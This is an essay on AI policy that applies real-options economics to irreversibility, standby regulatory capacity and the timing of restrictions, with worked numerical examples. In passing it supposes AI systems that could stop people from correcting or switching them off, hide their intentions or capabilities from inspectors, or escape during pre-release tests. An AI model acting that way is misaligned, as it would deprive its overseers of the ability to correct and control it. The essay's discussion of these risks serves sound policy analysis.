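Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that a planner who expects to learn more later should be more cautious now. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that their results were special cases. According to Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, he found one condition under which expected learning calls for more caution and another under which it calls for less. Roughly, his conditions concern how much one more unit of early emissions harms the best future still available, and how that harm changes with people's beliefs. If the harm rises faster and faster as people become surer of the bad case, learning raises its average, and they should emit less now. If it rises more and more slowly, they should emit more. In many models it does neither consistently, and Epstein's conditions give no answer.

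Learning can weaken the case for early caution, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world can safely emit either 40 or 100 more units of carbon dioxide, with equal chances, and that exceeding the limit would be so disastrous that no planner would risk it. The benefit in each of two periods grows with the logarithm of emissions, so each extra unit adds less than the last. A planner who will never learn the limit has to stay within 40 in total, and does best by emitting 20 in each period. A planner who will learn the limit before period 2 does best by emitting 25 in period 1, then 15 if the limit is 40 or 75 if it is 100.

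The emissions are equally permanent in both cases, yet the second planner is less cautious because she expects news. If the news is bad, she would still get it in time to stay within 40. The permanence of her early emissions would matter only if she might later want to undo some of them.

Ulph and Ulph show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions. They worked out their own condition under which learning calls for more caution, then added learning to an existing numerical model of warming. For most of the values they tried, a society that expected better information about the damage should cut its emissions less now than one that didn't. The cut could still be large, so this result alone doesn't imply what Times Higher Education reported, that cutting emissions would be economically damaging and that increasing them might even be beneficial.

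People's attitude to risk also matters. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider people who consume something that may harm them later, while science gradually reveals how harmful it is. They show that scientific progress is a reason for earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how much more she saves when her future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions quite restrictive but plausible.

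For one standard family of preferences, their condition holds only if a person would gladly accept a coin toss that will either double or halve everything she consumes. Many people would refuse, and for them the prospect of learning gives no extra reason to act early. One explanation is that better information will let people handle the danger better later, which reduces the need to prepare now. Someone who refuses the toss may still have good reason to act early because she dislikes the danger itself. The result also fits *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, since in this family a strong dislike of risk goes together with a strong resistance to shifting consumption between periods.

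A person who says "this step is irreversible and we will know more later" has not yet shown that we should hold back, because we might never learn anything that would make us want to reverse it.

### What AI could make permanent

A company can delete a model that it has kept to itself, so calling AI development as a whole irreversible is too coarse. Some steps are much harder to reverse, and the strength of the evidence for this varies a great deal from step to step.

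Publishing model weights is the best-supported case of irreversibility, since nobody can recall the copies. How much harm a particular release will cause is less certain. The danger may fade if newer systems overtake the model and people build defences against it, but a model that could help someone make a weapon might stay dangerous for a long time.

The claim that know-how spreads irreversibly is nearly as well supported, because nobody can make a published method secret again. Chips wear out and few factories can make the most advanced ones, so a government could slow their spread, but falling costs would work against it. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If a worldwide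 ban made chips ten times more expensive, progress at the historical rate would cancel the increase within about ten years. A real ban would presumably slow that progress too, so the increase would probably last longer.

The evidence that firms and states could become irreversibly dependent on AI is mostly analogy. Economies came to depend on electricity and then on the internet, and none could now give up either within a year. AI could go the same way as employers stop training junior staff and rebuild their software around it. The cost of going back would then rise gradually until it became prohibitive, at a point that is hard to predict. Any later restriction would also cost more the longer people had relied on what it took away.

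Loss of human control would be the most serious of these and is the most disputed. If AI systems became able to stop people from correcting them or switching them off, the change would be permanent almost by definition. Barnett and Scher are far more pessimistic than Winter and Bullock about whether this will happen. Nearly everyone agrees that published weights can't be recalled, but that agreement isn't evidence that people will lose control of AI, and it is misleading to argue as if it were.

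### What a restriction could make permanent

Delaying AI could also do irreversible harm, because people might die whom it would have saved. Around 60 million people die each year, so if AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 deaths. The 1% is invented, and nobody knows how much AI would improve medicine or how soon. A restriction on only the largest training runs would also leave today's medical tools in use. But any deaths caused by delay would be as permanent as the harms a restriction is meant to prevent, and the victims would be identifiable people who are alive now.

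There is good evidence that rules sometimes stick, but not always. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it, and a 2014 pause on funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous ended within a few years. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government meant to last three months, became part of a plan to close every reactor. The nuclear powers' 1958 pause in testing broke down in 1961, but a 1963 treaty still bans tests above ground. In the United States, nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules without a ban. Pindyck counts such political inertia as a sunk cost, since major policies are hard to adopt and hard to change once in place.

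A rule that lasts isn't necessarily a mistake. Few people, for example, want to go back to testing nuclear bombs in the open air. A lasting rule counts as a loss in the option argument only if it survives evidence that would have led people to reject it if they were choosing afresh. That may be true of some nuclear power rules, but we can't tell from the history alone how often it happens.

A lead lost to a rival is harder to assess. If one country restricts its companies and another doesn't, the cautious country falls behind, but companies have overtaken each other before and a gap of some months can close. The loss becomes permanent only if the rival uses its lead to keep others from catching up, such as by military means. People who expect AI to give its first owner overwhelming power worry about this much more than people who expect it to spread like other technologies. A restriction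 that covers both countries avoids the problem as long as each can check that the other is complying.

The greatest harm would come from a pause that never ends. Opponents of a long pause give several reasons why a temporary one might become permanent. Nobody currently knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, and a system might hide its intentions even from careful inspectors, so a rule that demanded proof might never be satisfied. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and officials might prefer to extend it. People who want to protect their jobs, or who like things as they are, would have reasons to support an extension. After several generations, a society might see technological stagnation as natural.

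Opponents also argue that a long pause would need something close to a world government. As computing gets cheaper, more people could train a powerful model, and any country that broke the agreement might become enormously rich. Governments have never eliminated tax havens, although the gains from being one are much smaller. Stopping every small laboratory might require surveillance on a scale that no free country would accept, and the damage this surveillance did to a country's institutions could outlast the pause.

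This is a serious objection to a ban lasting decades, but its two halves are in tension. If a pause can survive only under a global police state, and most governments would rather abandon the pause than accept one, then it will probably collapse long before anyone sees it as natural. An opponent could reasonably fear both outcomes, but a higher chance of one means a lower chance of the other. Neither follows from a restriction of a few months with a fixed end date, unless legislators extend it. The endless pause is the least well supported of these harms, much as loss of control is for AI itself, but both are large enough that even a fairly small probability would matter.

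### One argument, two uses

Because there are permanent losses on both sides, people who disagree completely about AI can use the same theory. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses it to argue against legislation. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that when a technology is new, it is often best to let the gap between technology and law grow, though many people worry about that gap. He argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, so the benefits of a new law have to make up for the flexibility it uses up.

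Rinehart admits that companies experience this waiting as uncertainty about future rules, which is one reason large firms ask for a single federal law. He thinks a badly designed state law would be worse. He adds that the government already has many tools, including consumer protection law, the power to recall products, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

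Rinehart is right that laws have sunk costs and that waiting can be worth more than acting on a guess. But he counts only what a bad law would make permanent and leaves out what AI might make permanent in the meantime. In Pindyck's example, that would mean counting the $1.330 billion that waiting saves and ignoring the $1.243 billion it loses. Existing consumer law may well be enough for a faulty product, which a company can withdraw, but it does much less about published weights or a dangerous training run. Rinehart also assumes that the government has an authority to hold in reserve, but the US government has no authority to stop a training run.

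His essay even supports some legislation. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Detection requires engineers, access to models and reports from companies, and a government may need new laws to get them. A bill requiring companies to report serious incidents would not limit anyone's research, and it would add to the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

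Other people use option value as a reason to delay powerful AI. They argue that the changes it brings will probably be irreversible and that people are still learning about it, so extra time before training the most powerful systems makes it less likely that humanity gets stuck with a bad outcome. Some add that raising the chance of an excellent future by two percentage points matters far more than reaching that future ten years sooner. If the alternative future is worth nothing and every year counts equally, the two gains are equal when the excellent future lasts 500 years, and delay is better if it lasts longer. Delay is worse for people alive now who hope to benefit themselves. The argument also depends entirely on the two-point gain, which is an assumption.

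A common objection is that large changes are harder to undo than small ones, so this reasoning seems to imply that people should always delay large changes. Following that advice in the past would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress, which seems wrong.

The industrial revolution is a counterexample to a rule of delaying anything large, but not to Arrow and Fisher's argument. In Britain in 1780, the change was uncertain, and some of it was permanent, since part of the carbon dioxide from the early coal is still in the air. But a delay of twenty years would have taught people very little. Nobody was studying the climate effects of coal, the physics that might have warned them came decades later, and much of what people learned about factories came from running them. No institution existed that could have used the findings to steer the change, and the delay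 would have kept many people poor for longer. Under these conditions, their argument supports going ahead.

Industrialisation went well on the whole, but people in 1780 didn't know it would, and a good result doesn't prove that caution would have been unreasonable. A short delay might have been sensible if they had also had a serious research programme and the means to act on its findings.

The example still puts a burden on anyone who wants to delay AI. They have to expect people to learn something during the delay, and say why people couldn't learn it without one and what they would do differently afterwards. Rinehart has a similar burden, because a regulator who waits needs to expect new information and be able to act on it.

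Both sides can also use the theory dishonestly. The precautionary principle, which appears in some international treaties and national laws, holds that the prospect of better science doesn't justify delaying preventive measures. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, think that irreversibility and people's dislike of risk and unknown odds may support it. But they warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can use the principle for demagogy or to protect domestic firms. A company that profits from the absence of rules can exploit the same lack of evidence by arguing for delay.

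### What standby capacity commits a government to

Standby capacity appeals to people on both sides because it seems to let the government keep both the benefits of AI and the ability to stop it. The economics gives this some support, since cheap early steps are easier to justify than expensive ones. In one version of Pindyck's example, society can choose how much to cut emissions, and each further ton costs more to cut than the last. When the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is worth $68 million more than acting at once, but when it costs $1,000, acting at once is worth $76 million more. Hiring engineers and writing a law are cheap compared with halting an industry. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a small cut in emissions prevents some damage straight away, while standby capacity restricts nothing until the government activates it.

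That difference means that a government that chooses standby capacity is letting AI development continue for now. Companies will keep publishing weights, researchers will keep sharing methods, and firms will become more dependent on AI. Activating the capacity later can't reverse any of this. For someone who thinks the irreversible harm is already under way, choosing standby capacity is a decision against restriction, even if its supporters call it neutral.

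The policy also commits the government to some assumptions. It makes sense only if evidence will probably arrive while a restriction can still help, and if officials would then act on it. It assumes that a restriction might one day be right, which some opponents of regulation deny, and that governments should be the ones to impose it. Some of the cost is also sunk. An engineer who learned to inspect training runs can find another job but can't get those years back, and a legal power may outlast the reasons for it and pass to less trustworthy officials.

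## Standby capacity as an option that has to be built

Winter and Bullock make the fullest case for accepting these commitments and paying for the capacity early. Their argument rests on four assumptions, each supporting a different step.

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. If it were fifty years away, today's governments could leave the matter to their successors.
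2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, how much good or harm they will bring, or how best to govern them. This is the reason not to write detailed rules yet.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. This is the reason to expect that the capacity will find a use.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists. This is the reason to start now.

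They cite the Audio Home Recording Act as a reason to hold back on rules, because personal computers made that 1992 US law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But they also argue that some oversight is inevitable, comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy.

Even if oversight is inevitable, restriction may not be, because a government could audit companies and collect reports for decades without ever having the power to stop a training run. The argument from uncertainty also has a gap. As the valley example showed, uncertainty is a reason to hold back only if people expect to know more later, and Winter and Bullock don't list that expectation among their assumptions.

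Someone could also accept all four assumptions and conclude that governments should build the capacity and use it as soon as it works. An online preview of Winter and Bullock's essay includes a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules. The full essay drops it from the list and relies instead on an optimistic rule of thumb about new technologies. A reader who rejects that optimism still has most of the essay's reasons for building the capacity, but much less reason to leave it unused.

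### Buying an option instead of keeping one

The planner in the valley kept her option by doing nothing, because the land stayed wild without anyone hiring staff or passing a law. A government doesn't yet have the option to restrict AI, so it has to spend money to create one, and it can't recover most of that money if the option turns out to be useless.

In the old dam example, the tests cost $3 million and were worth $4.6 million to the council because it could empty the reservoir after a warning. Suppose the council must first fit a sluice gate, which costs $1 million. If a contractor can fit it within a week, the council should order the tests and buy the gate only after a warning. Warnings come 17% of the time, so the gate costs $0.17 million on average and the council comes out $1.43 million ahead. If fitting the gate takes two years, a bad dam will fail before a gate ordered after a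 warning is ready. The council then has to buy the gate before it sees the results, and it comes out only $0.6 million ahead.

At $2 million, the council should buy a gate that takes a week to fit but not one that takes two years. A long build time makes the gate a worse purchase. But if a slow-to-build gate is still worth buying, the council has to pay for it before knowing whether the dam is bad.

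Economists who study sunk investments would normally advise putting off such a payment. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel found that when a project is irreversible and its costs and benefits both change unpredictably, a firm shouldn't invest as soon as the benefits exceed the costs, because investing gives up the value of waiting. The same goes for standby capacity. A government that hasn't built it can still do so later, so it now holds an option to buy the option of restricting AI.

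Majd and Pindyck (1987) studied projects with a similar structure in *Time to build, option value, and investment decisions*. A firm pays for the project in stages, can't build faster than a maximum rate, and earns nothing until the project is complete. It can change its spending as news arrives, so each payment buys the right to make the next one. Ordinary project appraisal treats the spending plan as fixed, so it misses this option. Calculations by Majd and Pindyck, and by McDonald and Siegel, imply that in many cases a firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost.

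A government that applied this hurdle to standby capacity would want $2 of expected benefit for every $1 it spent. But the hurdle is suitable only if the opportunity will remain after the wait. A firm that builds a factory two years late usually loses two years of profit, but if a government waits that long to build standby capacity, a restriction might no longer help.

### What long build times do to the advice

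*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) works out what happens when capacity that arrives late is costly. It models an electricity company that has to meet demand that grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year, with unpredictable swings. A shortage costs the company two and a half times as much per megawatt as idle capacity.

When a power station takes one year to build, uncertainty makes the company wait, as the usual theory predicts. If demand is almost steady, the company starts a new station once its capacity, including stations under construction, falls about 70 megawatts short of demand. If demand typically swings by 450 megawatts a year, the company waits until the shortfall reaches about 440 megawatts, which delays the next station by about a year on average.

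When a station takes eight years to build, larger swings in demand make the company start only slightly earlier. Bar-Ilan and colleagues explain that a company that could build instantly would worry only about being stuck with a station it doesn't need, since it could add capacity whenever demand rose. With a long build time, it could also be short of capacity for years. Uncertainty makes both mistakes more likely, so the reasons for waiting and for hurrying roughly cancel out.

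In a version of the model where the company gives future costs the same weight as present ones, uncertainty stops affecting the plan once the build time passes a threshold, which is shorter when shortages cost more relative to idle capacity. The threshold is about ten months if shortages cost two and a half times as much as idle capacity, 1.7 years if the two cost the same, and more than seven years if shortages cost a tenth as much. People who believe that being caught without standby capacity would be far worse than paying for an idle agency therefore have reason to take even fairly short build times seriously.

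Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange had already reached a similar result about timing in their 1996 article *Investment Lags*, using a more standard model of a firm deciding whether to enter a market. A firm can limit its losses by abandoning a project if prices fall, but if it waits to start, it will miss the early part of any boom. More uncertainty can therefore lead firms to invest sooner.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked their model and found that uncertainty always discourages investment when the lag is short. With a long lag, moderate uncertainty encourages investment, but beyond some point more uncertainty discourages it. Longer lags widen the range in which uncertainty encourages investment. Uncertainty about AI is very large, so it may fall outside that range.

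Other models disagree even about whether a lag is a reason to start early. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, describe the conventional view that longer lags make firms more demanding about what they invest in. The effect reverses if the firm can undo enough of the project or if the project's value is growing fast enough. Standby capacity may partly meet both conditions, because only some of its cost is sunk and the stakes in AI seem to be rising.

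Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, models a cautious investor who doesn't know a project's odds and judges it by the worst odds she thinks possible. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays out once, and investors expect its value to grow by 10% a year. Using Delaney's formula and her other figures, an investor who trusts that forecast and faces no lag between investing and completion should wait until the project is worth 235. An eight-year lag alone lowers this threshold to 106, since the value should keep growing during the lag. Caution alone lowers it to 116 if the investor fears that the value will shrink by 10% a year, because holding the option then looks less attractive. Together, however, the lag and caution raise the threshold to 258, because the investor plans for the value to shrink throughout the lag.

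An official who applies this reasoning to AI has to decide which outcome is worst. If the worst outcome is an agency that never does anything useful, caution and a long build time together are a reason to delay building. If it is an AI system that nobody can control, caution is a reason to start building, because the capacity would be worth most in that case.

Unlike the electricity company, a government may never need the standby capacity it builds. Demand for electricity keeps growing in the model, so a company that builds too early will still need the station eventually. A long build time can weaken or reverse the usual advice to wait, but whether it does so for AI depends on how likely the need is and how much warning the government will get.

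A government can limit its losses on capacity it turns out not to need by building in stages. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* points out that a construction lag gives the investor an extra option, to abandon the project before it is finished. Suppose capacity costs $4.5 billion in three equal yearly payments, and there is a 20% chance that evidence in the first year will show that it isn't needed. A government that can stop after the first payment expects to spend $3.9 billion instead of $4.5 billion. This saving depends on the government being willing to stop, and agencies tend to find reasons to continue.

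### The value of building now

The value of ready capacity depends on notice and build time. Notice is the time between evidence strong enough to justify a restriction and the last moment at which a restriction would still help. Build time is how long a government takes to create working capacity from nothing. Ready capacity helps only when notice is shorter than the build time but long enough to activate the capacity. With more notice, a government that waited can still act, and with less, even a prepared government will be too late.

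The value of paying early, compared with building only after a warning, is then:

net value of building now = p·w·e·D − K − (1 − p)·r·C

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, and all the figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that AI will need restricting | 0.10 |
| w | Chance, if it does, that notice is long enough to activate ready capacity but too short to build it | 0.40 |
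| e | Effectiveness, the chance that a government able to restrict AI does so and succeeds | 0.30 |
| D | Loss that an effective restriction avoids, minus the cost of the restriction | 1,000 |
| K | Cost of the capacity | 4.5 |
| r | Added chance of wrongful activation, a restriction that AI didn't need, because the capacity exists | 0 |
| C | Cost of a wrongful activation | 200 |

Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds like this one, 100 need to restrict AI, and 40 of those have enough notice to use ready capacity but not enough to build it. The restriction works in 12 of the 40 and saves $1,000 billion each time, an average gain of $12 billion across all 1,000 worlds. The capacity costs $4.5 billion, so building it now is worth a net $7.5 billion.

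If p is lower and everything else stays the same, the gain shrinks in proportion. It covers the cost as long as p is above 3.75%, since 0.0375 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 4.5. A government that wanted the gain to be twice the cost, as the real-options calculations often suggest, would need a p of at least 7.5%.

A loss of $1 trillion is roughly 1% of what the world produces in a year, so these figures don't depend on a risk of human extinction. People who believe in that risk would put D much higher, and for them K hardly matters. The effectiveness of 30% allows for officials who hesitate and companies that evade the rules, but the formula leaves out what a failed restriction would cost. Setting r to zero also assumes that having the capacity would not cause the gain to be lost. This favors the proposal, because with C at 200 each percentage point of r would subtract 1.8.

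### What the government could still get by waiting

In the example, suppose there is a 30% chance that notice exceeds the build time and a 30% chance that it is too short for any response. The remaining 40% is w. A government with ready capacity can act on what it learns in 70% of the cases where AI needs restricting, so learning is worth 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 21 to it. A government that waits can act only in the 30% of cases where notice exceeds the build time, so learning is worth 9 to it.

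The difference of 12 is the gain from building now, before subtracting the cost of 4.5. Fisher and Hanemann's rule for the polluted lake gives the same net gain of 7.5. An analyst who ignored learning would see no use for idle capacity and value it at −4.5. The rule adds the value of information to a government that has built (21) and subtracts its value to one that hasn't (9), which brings the total to 7.5. Crediting standby capacity with the full 21 would include 9 that the government could have had without paying in advance.

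The formula slightly overstates K, because a government that waits may still pay to build later. It would build in time to restrict AI in 3% of cases, which adds 0.135 to the expected cost of waiting. Building now therefore costs only about 4.4 more.

Building late may also produce worse capacity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will take over advanced AI development around 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock don't share his certainty, but they compare a government in that position to a student working through the night before an exam. If hurried capacity is only half as effective, waiting is worth 4.5 instead of 9, and the gain from building now rises from 12 to 16.5.

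A government that accepts all these figures might still prefer to start next year. Suppose that an occasion to use the capacity, if one comes, is equally likely to come in any of the ten years after the capacity would have been ready if work started now. Starting a year late then forfeits a tenth of the gain, or 1.2. But the government also delays spending 4.5, which is worth about 0.2 at 5% interest, and avoids spending it at all if the year's evidence shows that nobody needs the capacity. By Bernanke's rule, waiting is better only if the chance of such evidence is at least 23%, enough to make up the difference. A year of AI research would have to be unusually reassuring to rule out any need for restriction, although a government with a much lower p might reasonably hope for that.

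### Standby capacity or a restriction now

The same numbers can show when a government should stop waiting for evidence and restrict AI at once. Restricting now gains an average of $300 billion (30% of $1,000 billion) if AI needed restricting, and loses $200 billion if it didn't. The government also has to pay for the capacity, because it can't enforce a restriction without staff and legal powers. The table gives the value of each policy in billions of dollars, compared with never restricting AI.

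| Chance that AI will need restricting | Build only after a warning | Build standby capacity now | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | −0.3 | −194.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 16.5 | −154.5 |
| 50% | 45 | 100.5 | 45.5 |
| 80% | 72 | 163.5 | 195.5 |

Restricting now beats standby capacity only if p, the probability that AI needs restricting, is above about 69%. The two policies have the same result when AI needs restricting and a prepared government would have time to act. Restricting now does better in the 30% of dangerous cases where notice is too short for even a prepared government to act, an expected gain of 90p. It does worse when AI doesn't need restricting, an expected loss of 200(1 − p). The gain and loss are equal when p is 200/290, or about 69%.

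If the only choices were to restrict AI now or never, restricting now would be better once p passed 41%. Standby capacity raises that threshold to 69% because it adds a third choice, waiting with the ability to restrict later, which keeps most of the protection and avoids most of the loss from being wrong. Between 41% and 69%, restricting now is better than never restricting, but waiting with standby capacity is better than both.

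The 69% threshold depends heavily on how the loss compares with the cost of a mistaken restriction. If D is 10,000 instead of 1,000, restricting now is better once p passes 18%. In Pindyck's pollution example, making the bad outcome worse did not strengthen the case for acting at once, because society could still act after the news arrived. With AI it does, because in three dangerous cases out of ten the news comes too late to act on. Someone who thinks extinction is at stake could therefore reject standby capacity as too little, even with p well below one half.

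A restriction imposed today would probably be less effective than one imposed later with trained staff and tested procedures, though the comparison also assumes that the two would be equally effective. So even a government that wants to restrict AI at once has reason to build the capacity as fast as it can.

### How notice decides the matter

The term w matters most in the formula and is the easiest to get wrong. With the other values from the example, building now is worthwhile only if w is at least 15%. If w is 10%, building now produces a net loss of 1.5.

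A low w can come from two opposite beliefs. One person may expect trouble to build slowly and visibly enough that governments will nearly always have time to create the capacity once they see it coming. Another may expect no usable warning, perhaps because a dangerous system would hide what it can do. Neither should pay for standby capacity, but the first should wait, while the second has to choose between restricting AI now and never restricting it. The proposal is for people who expect some warning but not years of it.

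Winter and Bullock write that if governments start building only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, the window for proportionate action "will likely have closed". They are claiming that governments will get less notice than they need to build. Their fourth assumption supports this claim because it implies a long build time. But their argument also requires enough notice for a prepared government to act, and a long build time doesn't show that there will be enough.

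Faster AI progress could raise or lower w, the chance that notice is long enough to use ready capacity but too short to build it, although people often argue that faster progress makes preparation more urgent. With shorter notice, the government can no longer build in time in some cases where it otherwise could have, so only ready capacity would help. But in some cases where ready capacity would have helped, nothing will. Suppose faster progress lowers the chance of long notice from 30% to 10% and raises the chance of useless notice from 30% to 60%. Then w falls from 40% to 30%, and the net value of building now falls from 7.5 to 4.5, even though the danger is harder to escape.

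A government has little control over how fast AI develops, but it can shorten the time it needs to activate its standby capacity. An official who can suspend a training run within days can act on warnings that would come too late for one who must first ask a legislature for permission. In the example, each ten percentage points moved from useless notice into w adds 3 to the value of building now, two thirds of the cost of the capacity.

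## Whether evidence about AI risk will arrive, and from what

The power to suspend a training run within days helps an official only if she sees evidence that justifies using it. People can learn about the dangers of AI in three ways. They can wait to see whether harm appears, build and use more powerful systems and watch what happens, or pay for tests, inspections and reports that look for the danger. Only the third is part of standby capacity. A government that builds no standby capacity will still learn from the passage of time and from whatever companies release, but it may be unable to act on what it learns.

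On average, learning doesn't change p, the chance that AI will need restricting. The dam tests moved the council's estimate from 10% up to 47% or down to 2%, but weighted by how often each result occurs, those figures average 10%. So anyone who feels sure that the evidence will be alarming should already have a higher p. The formula depends on when the evidence arrives, because that determines w, the chance that only ready capacity would be in time.

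### Waiting to see

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked how fast a society should adopt a powerful new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will strike at some unknown date, and every sector still using it after that will do harm. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up AI even after learning that it harms their students.

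People in this economy learn only from the disaster itself. Each year without one makes them a little more confident that none is coming, so no news is good news. If μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes if it is, μ falls by about λμ(1 − μ) a year. A sector should switch to the new technology when:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

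Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, δ is the harm the new technology would then do per unit of quality, and ρ is the interest rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on.

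Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. If it is dangerous, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop. The harm in each of those sectors is between one and five times its output. The interest rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the old and new technologies start out equally good.

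Suppose the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and twenty years have passed without a sign of danger. The probability that the technology is dangerous has fallen from 20% to 8.4%, and the chance of being trapped in any one year is 0.21%. A sector that produces 1 a year with the old technology would produce 1.13 with the new one, a gain of 0.13. The safest sector would lose 50 if trapped, so its expected loss is 0.11 a year and it should switch. A sector where the harm is twice the output would lose about 130, so its expected loss is 0.27 a year and it should wait about nine more years.

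The table gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology, calculated from their formula for the two growth rates they chose.

| Quiet years so far | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The faster-growing technology is worth trying earlier but should then spread more slowly, partly because a sector that is stuck with the technology does more harm as the technology becomes more capable. Also, when output is growing almost as fast as the interest rate, a few years' delay is a small loss compared with everything still to come.

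The surprising result about growth depends on the assumption that harm rises in proportion to the technology's ability and exceeds its benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman say the result can reverse in sectors where the technology would still be worth having after a disaster. They also find that companies switch to the technology too early because they count only the harm they suffer themselves, so learning by waiting requires someone with the power to make them wait. They find that a government could improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology for some years.

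Applied to standby capacity, their arithmetic suggests that quiet years reassure people very slowly. At the same rate of learning, a p of 10% would fall to 9.6% after one quiet year. It would fall below 3.75%, the point at which the capacity in the earlier example stops covering its cost, only after about 21 quiet years. A government that delays building for a year in the hope of reassurance is therefore unlikely to get much from the passage of time alone.

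Quiet years may justify even less reassurance than this. The rate λ stays constant in the model, whereas AI systems become more capable every year. If only much more capable systems could cause a disaster, quiet years with today's systems would be weak evidence that later ones are safe, just as a dam that has held back a half-full reservoir might still fail when the reservoir is full.

### Building it and watching

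In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, even if none do. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can often recognise misuse before a technology has spread everywhere. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and shows that the results depend heavily on it. In his own model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and are more likely to discover it the more they use it.

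Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and does harm of 4 in each period if it is dangerous. Benefits and harms in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. A planner who thinks there is a 30% chance of danger expects to lose 0.2 by adopting the technology in the first period. But using it everywhere reveals whether it is dangerous, and if she can then abandon it, she expects to gain 0.63 in the second period. She should therefore adopt it, even though she expects it to be harmful on balance, solely to learn whether it is dangerous. If she couldn't abandon it, she would expect to lose 0.38 over the two periods and should not adopt it.

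Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning by use makes an optimist more cautious. It can make a mild pessimist bolder, because limited use, like the valley planner's trial on a tenth of her land, might show that the technology is safe.

The kind of learning that applies to AI depends on the danger. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can break into a computer, but not what ten years of AI tutors will do to schoolchildren. Gans warns that a new social media algorithm may look harmless until millions of people have changed their behaviour around it. For the dangers that might justify a halt, the most useful evidence probably comes from building a powerful model and studying it before release. This is easier to reverse than releasing the model, but the model might escape during the tests.

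Starting from the same premise, Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) argues that holding companies liable for harm often works better than restricting a technology in advance. He mentions leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, where governments recognised the harm and then pushed industry towards alternatives. Those harms built up over decades and left governments able to respond. Liability is much less useful against a harm that bankrupts the company responsible, and useless if nobody survives to sue.

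### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Until recently, economists modelled waiting and scaling separately, though in practice they happen together. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them. In the model, a company chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company and the regulator both learn more as the technology grows and as time passes, because some side effects show up only after years at the same scale. The company learns at least as much as the regulator. It also takes more risks than society would like, either because others bear much of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains.

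Their proposal is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each date and revises it as evidence comes in, and the company may choose any scale up to that maximum. The regulator sets the maximum at the scale she would choose for that date if she ran the technology herself with only the information she has.

Their first theorem shows that, whatever the company privately knows and however reckless it is within the model's assumptions, this limit leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had run the technology herself. No other rule or tax can guarantee more. The reason is that a company that cares less about harm than society does will hold back only when society has an even stronger reason to want it to. Suppose society would gain 10 from a further step if the technology is safe and lose 10 if it isn't, while the company would gain 10 or lose only 5. The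 regulator thinks there is a 40% chance of danger, so she allows the step, which is worth 2 to society on average. The company's private tests will put the chance of danger at either 80% or zero, with equal odds. At 80%, the company expects to lose 2, so it stops voluntarily, and society avoids an expected loss of 6. At zero, it goes ahead and society gains 10. Society's average gain therefore rises from 2 to 5.

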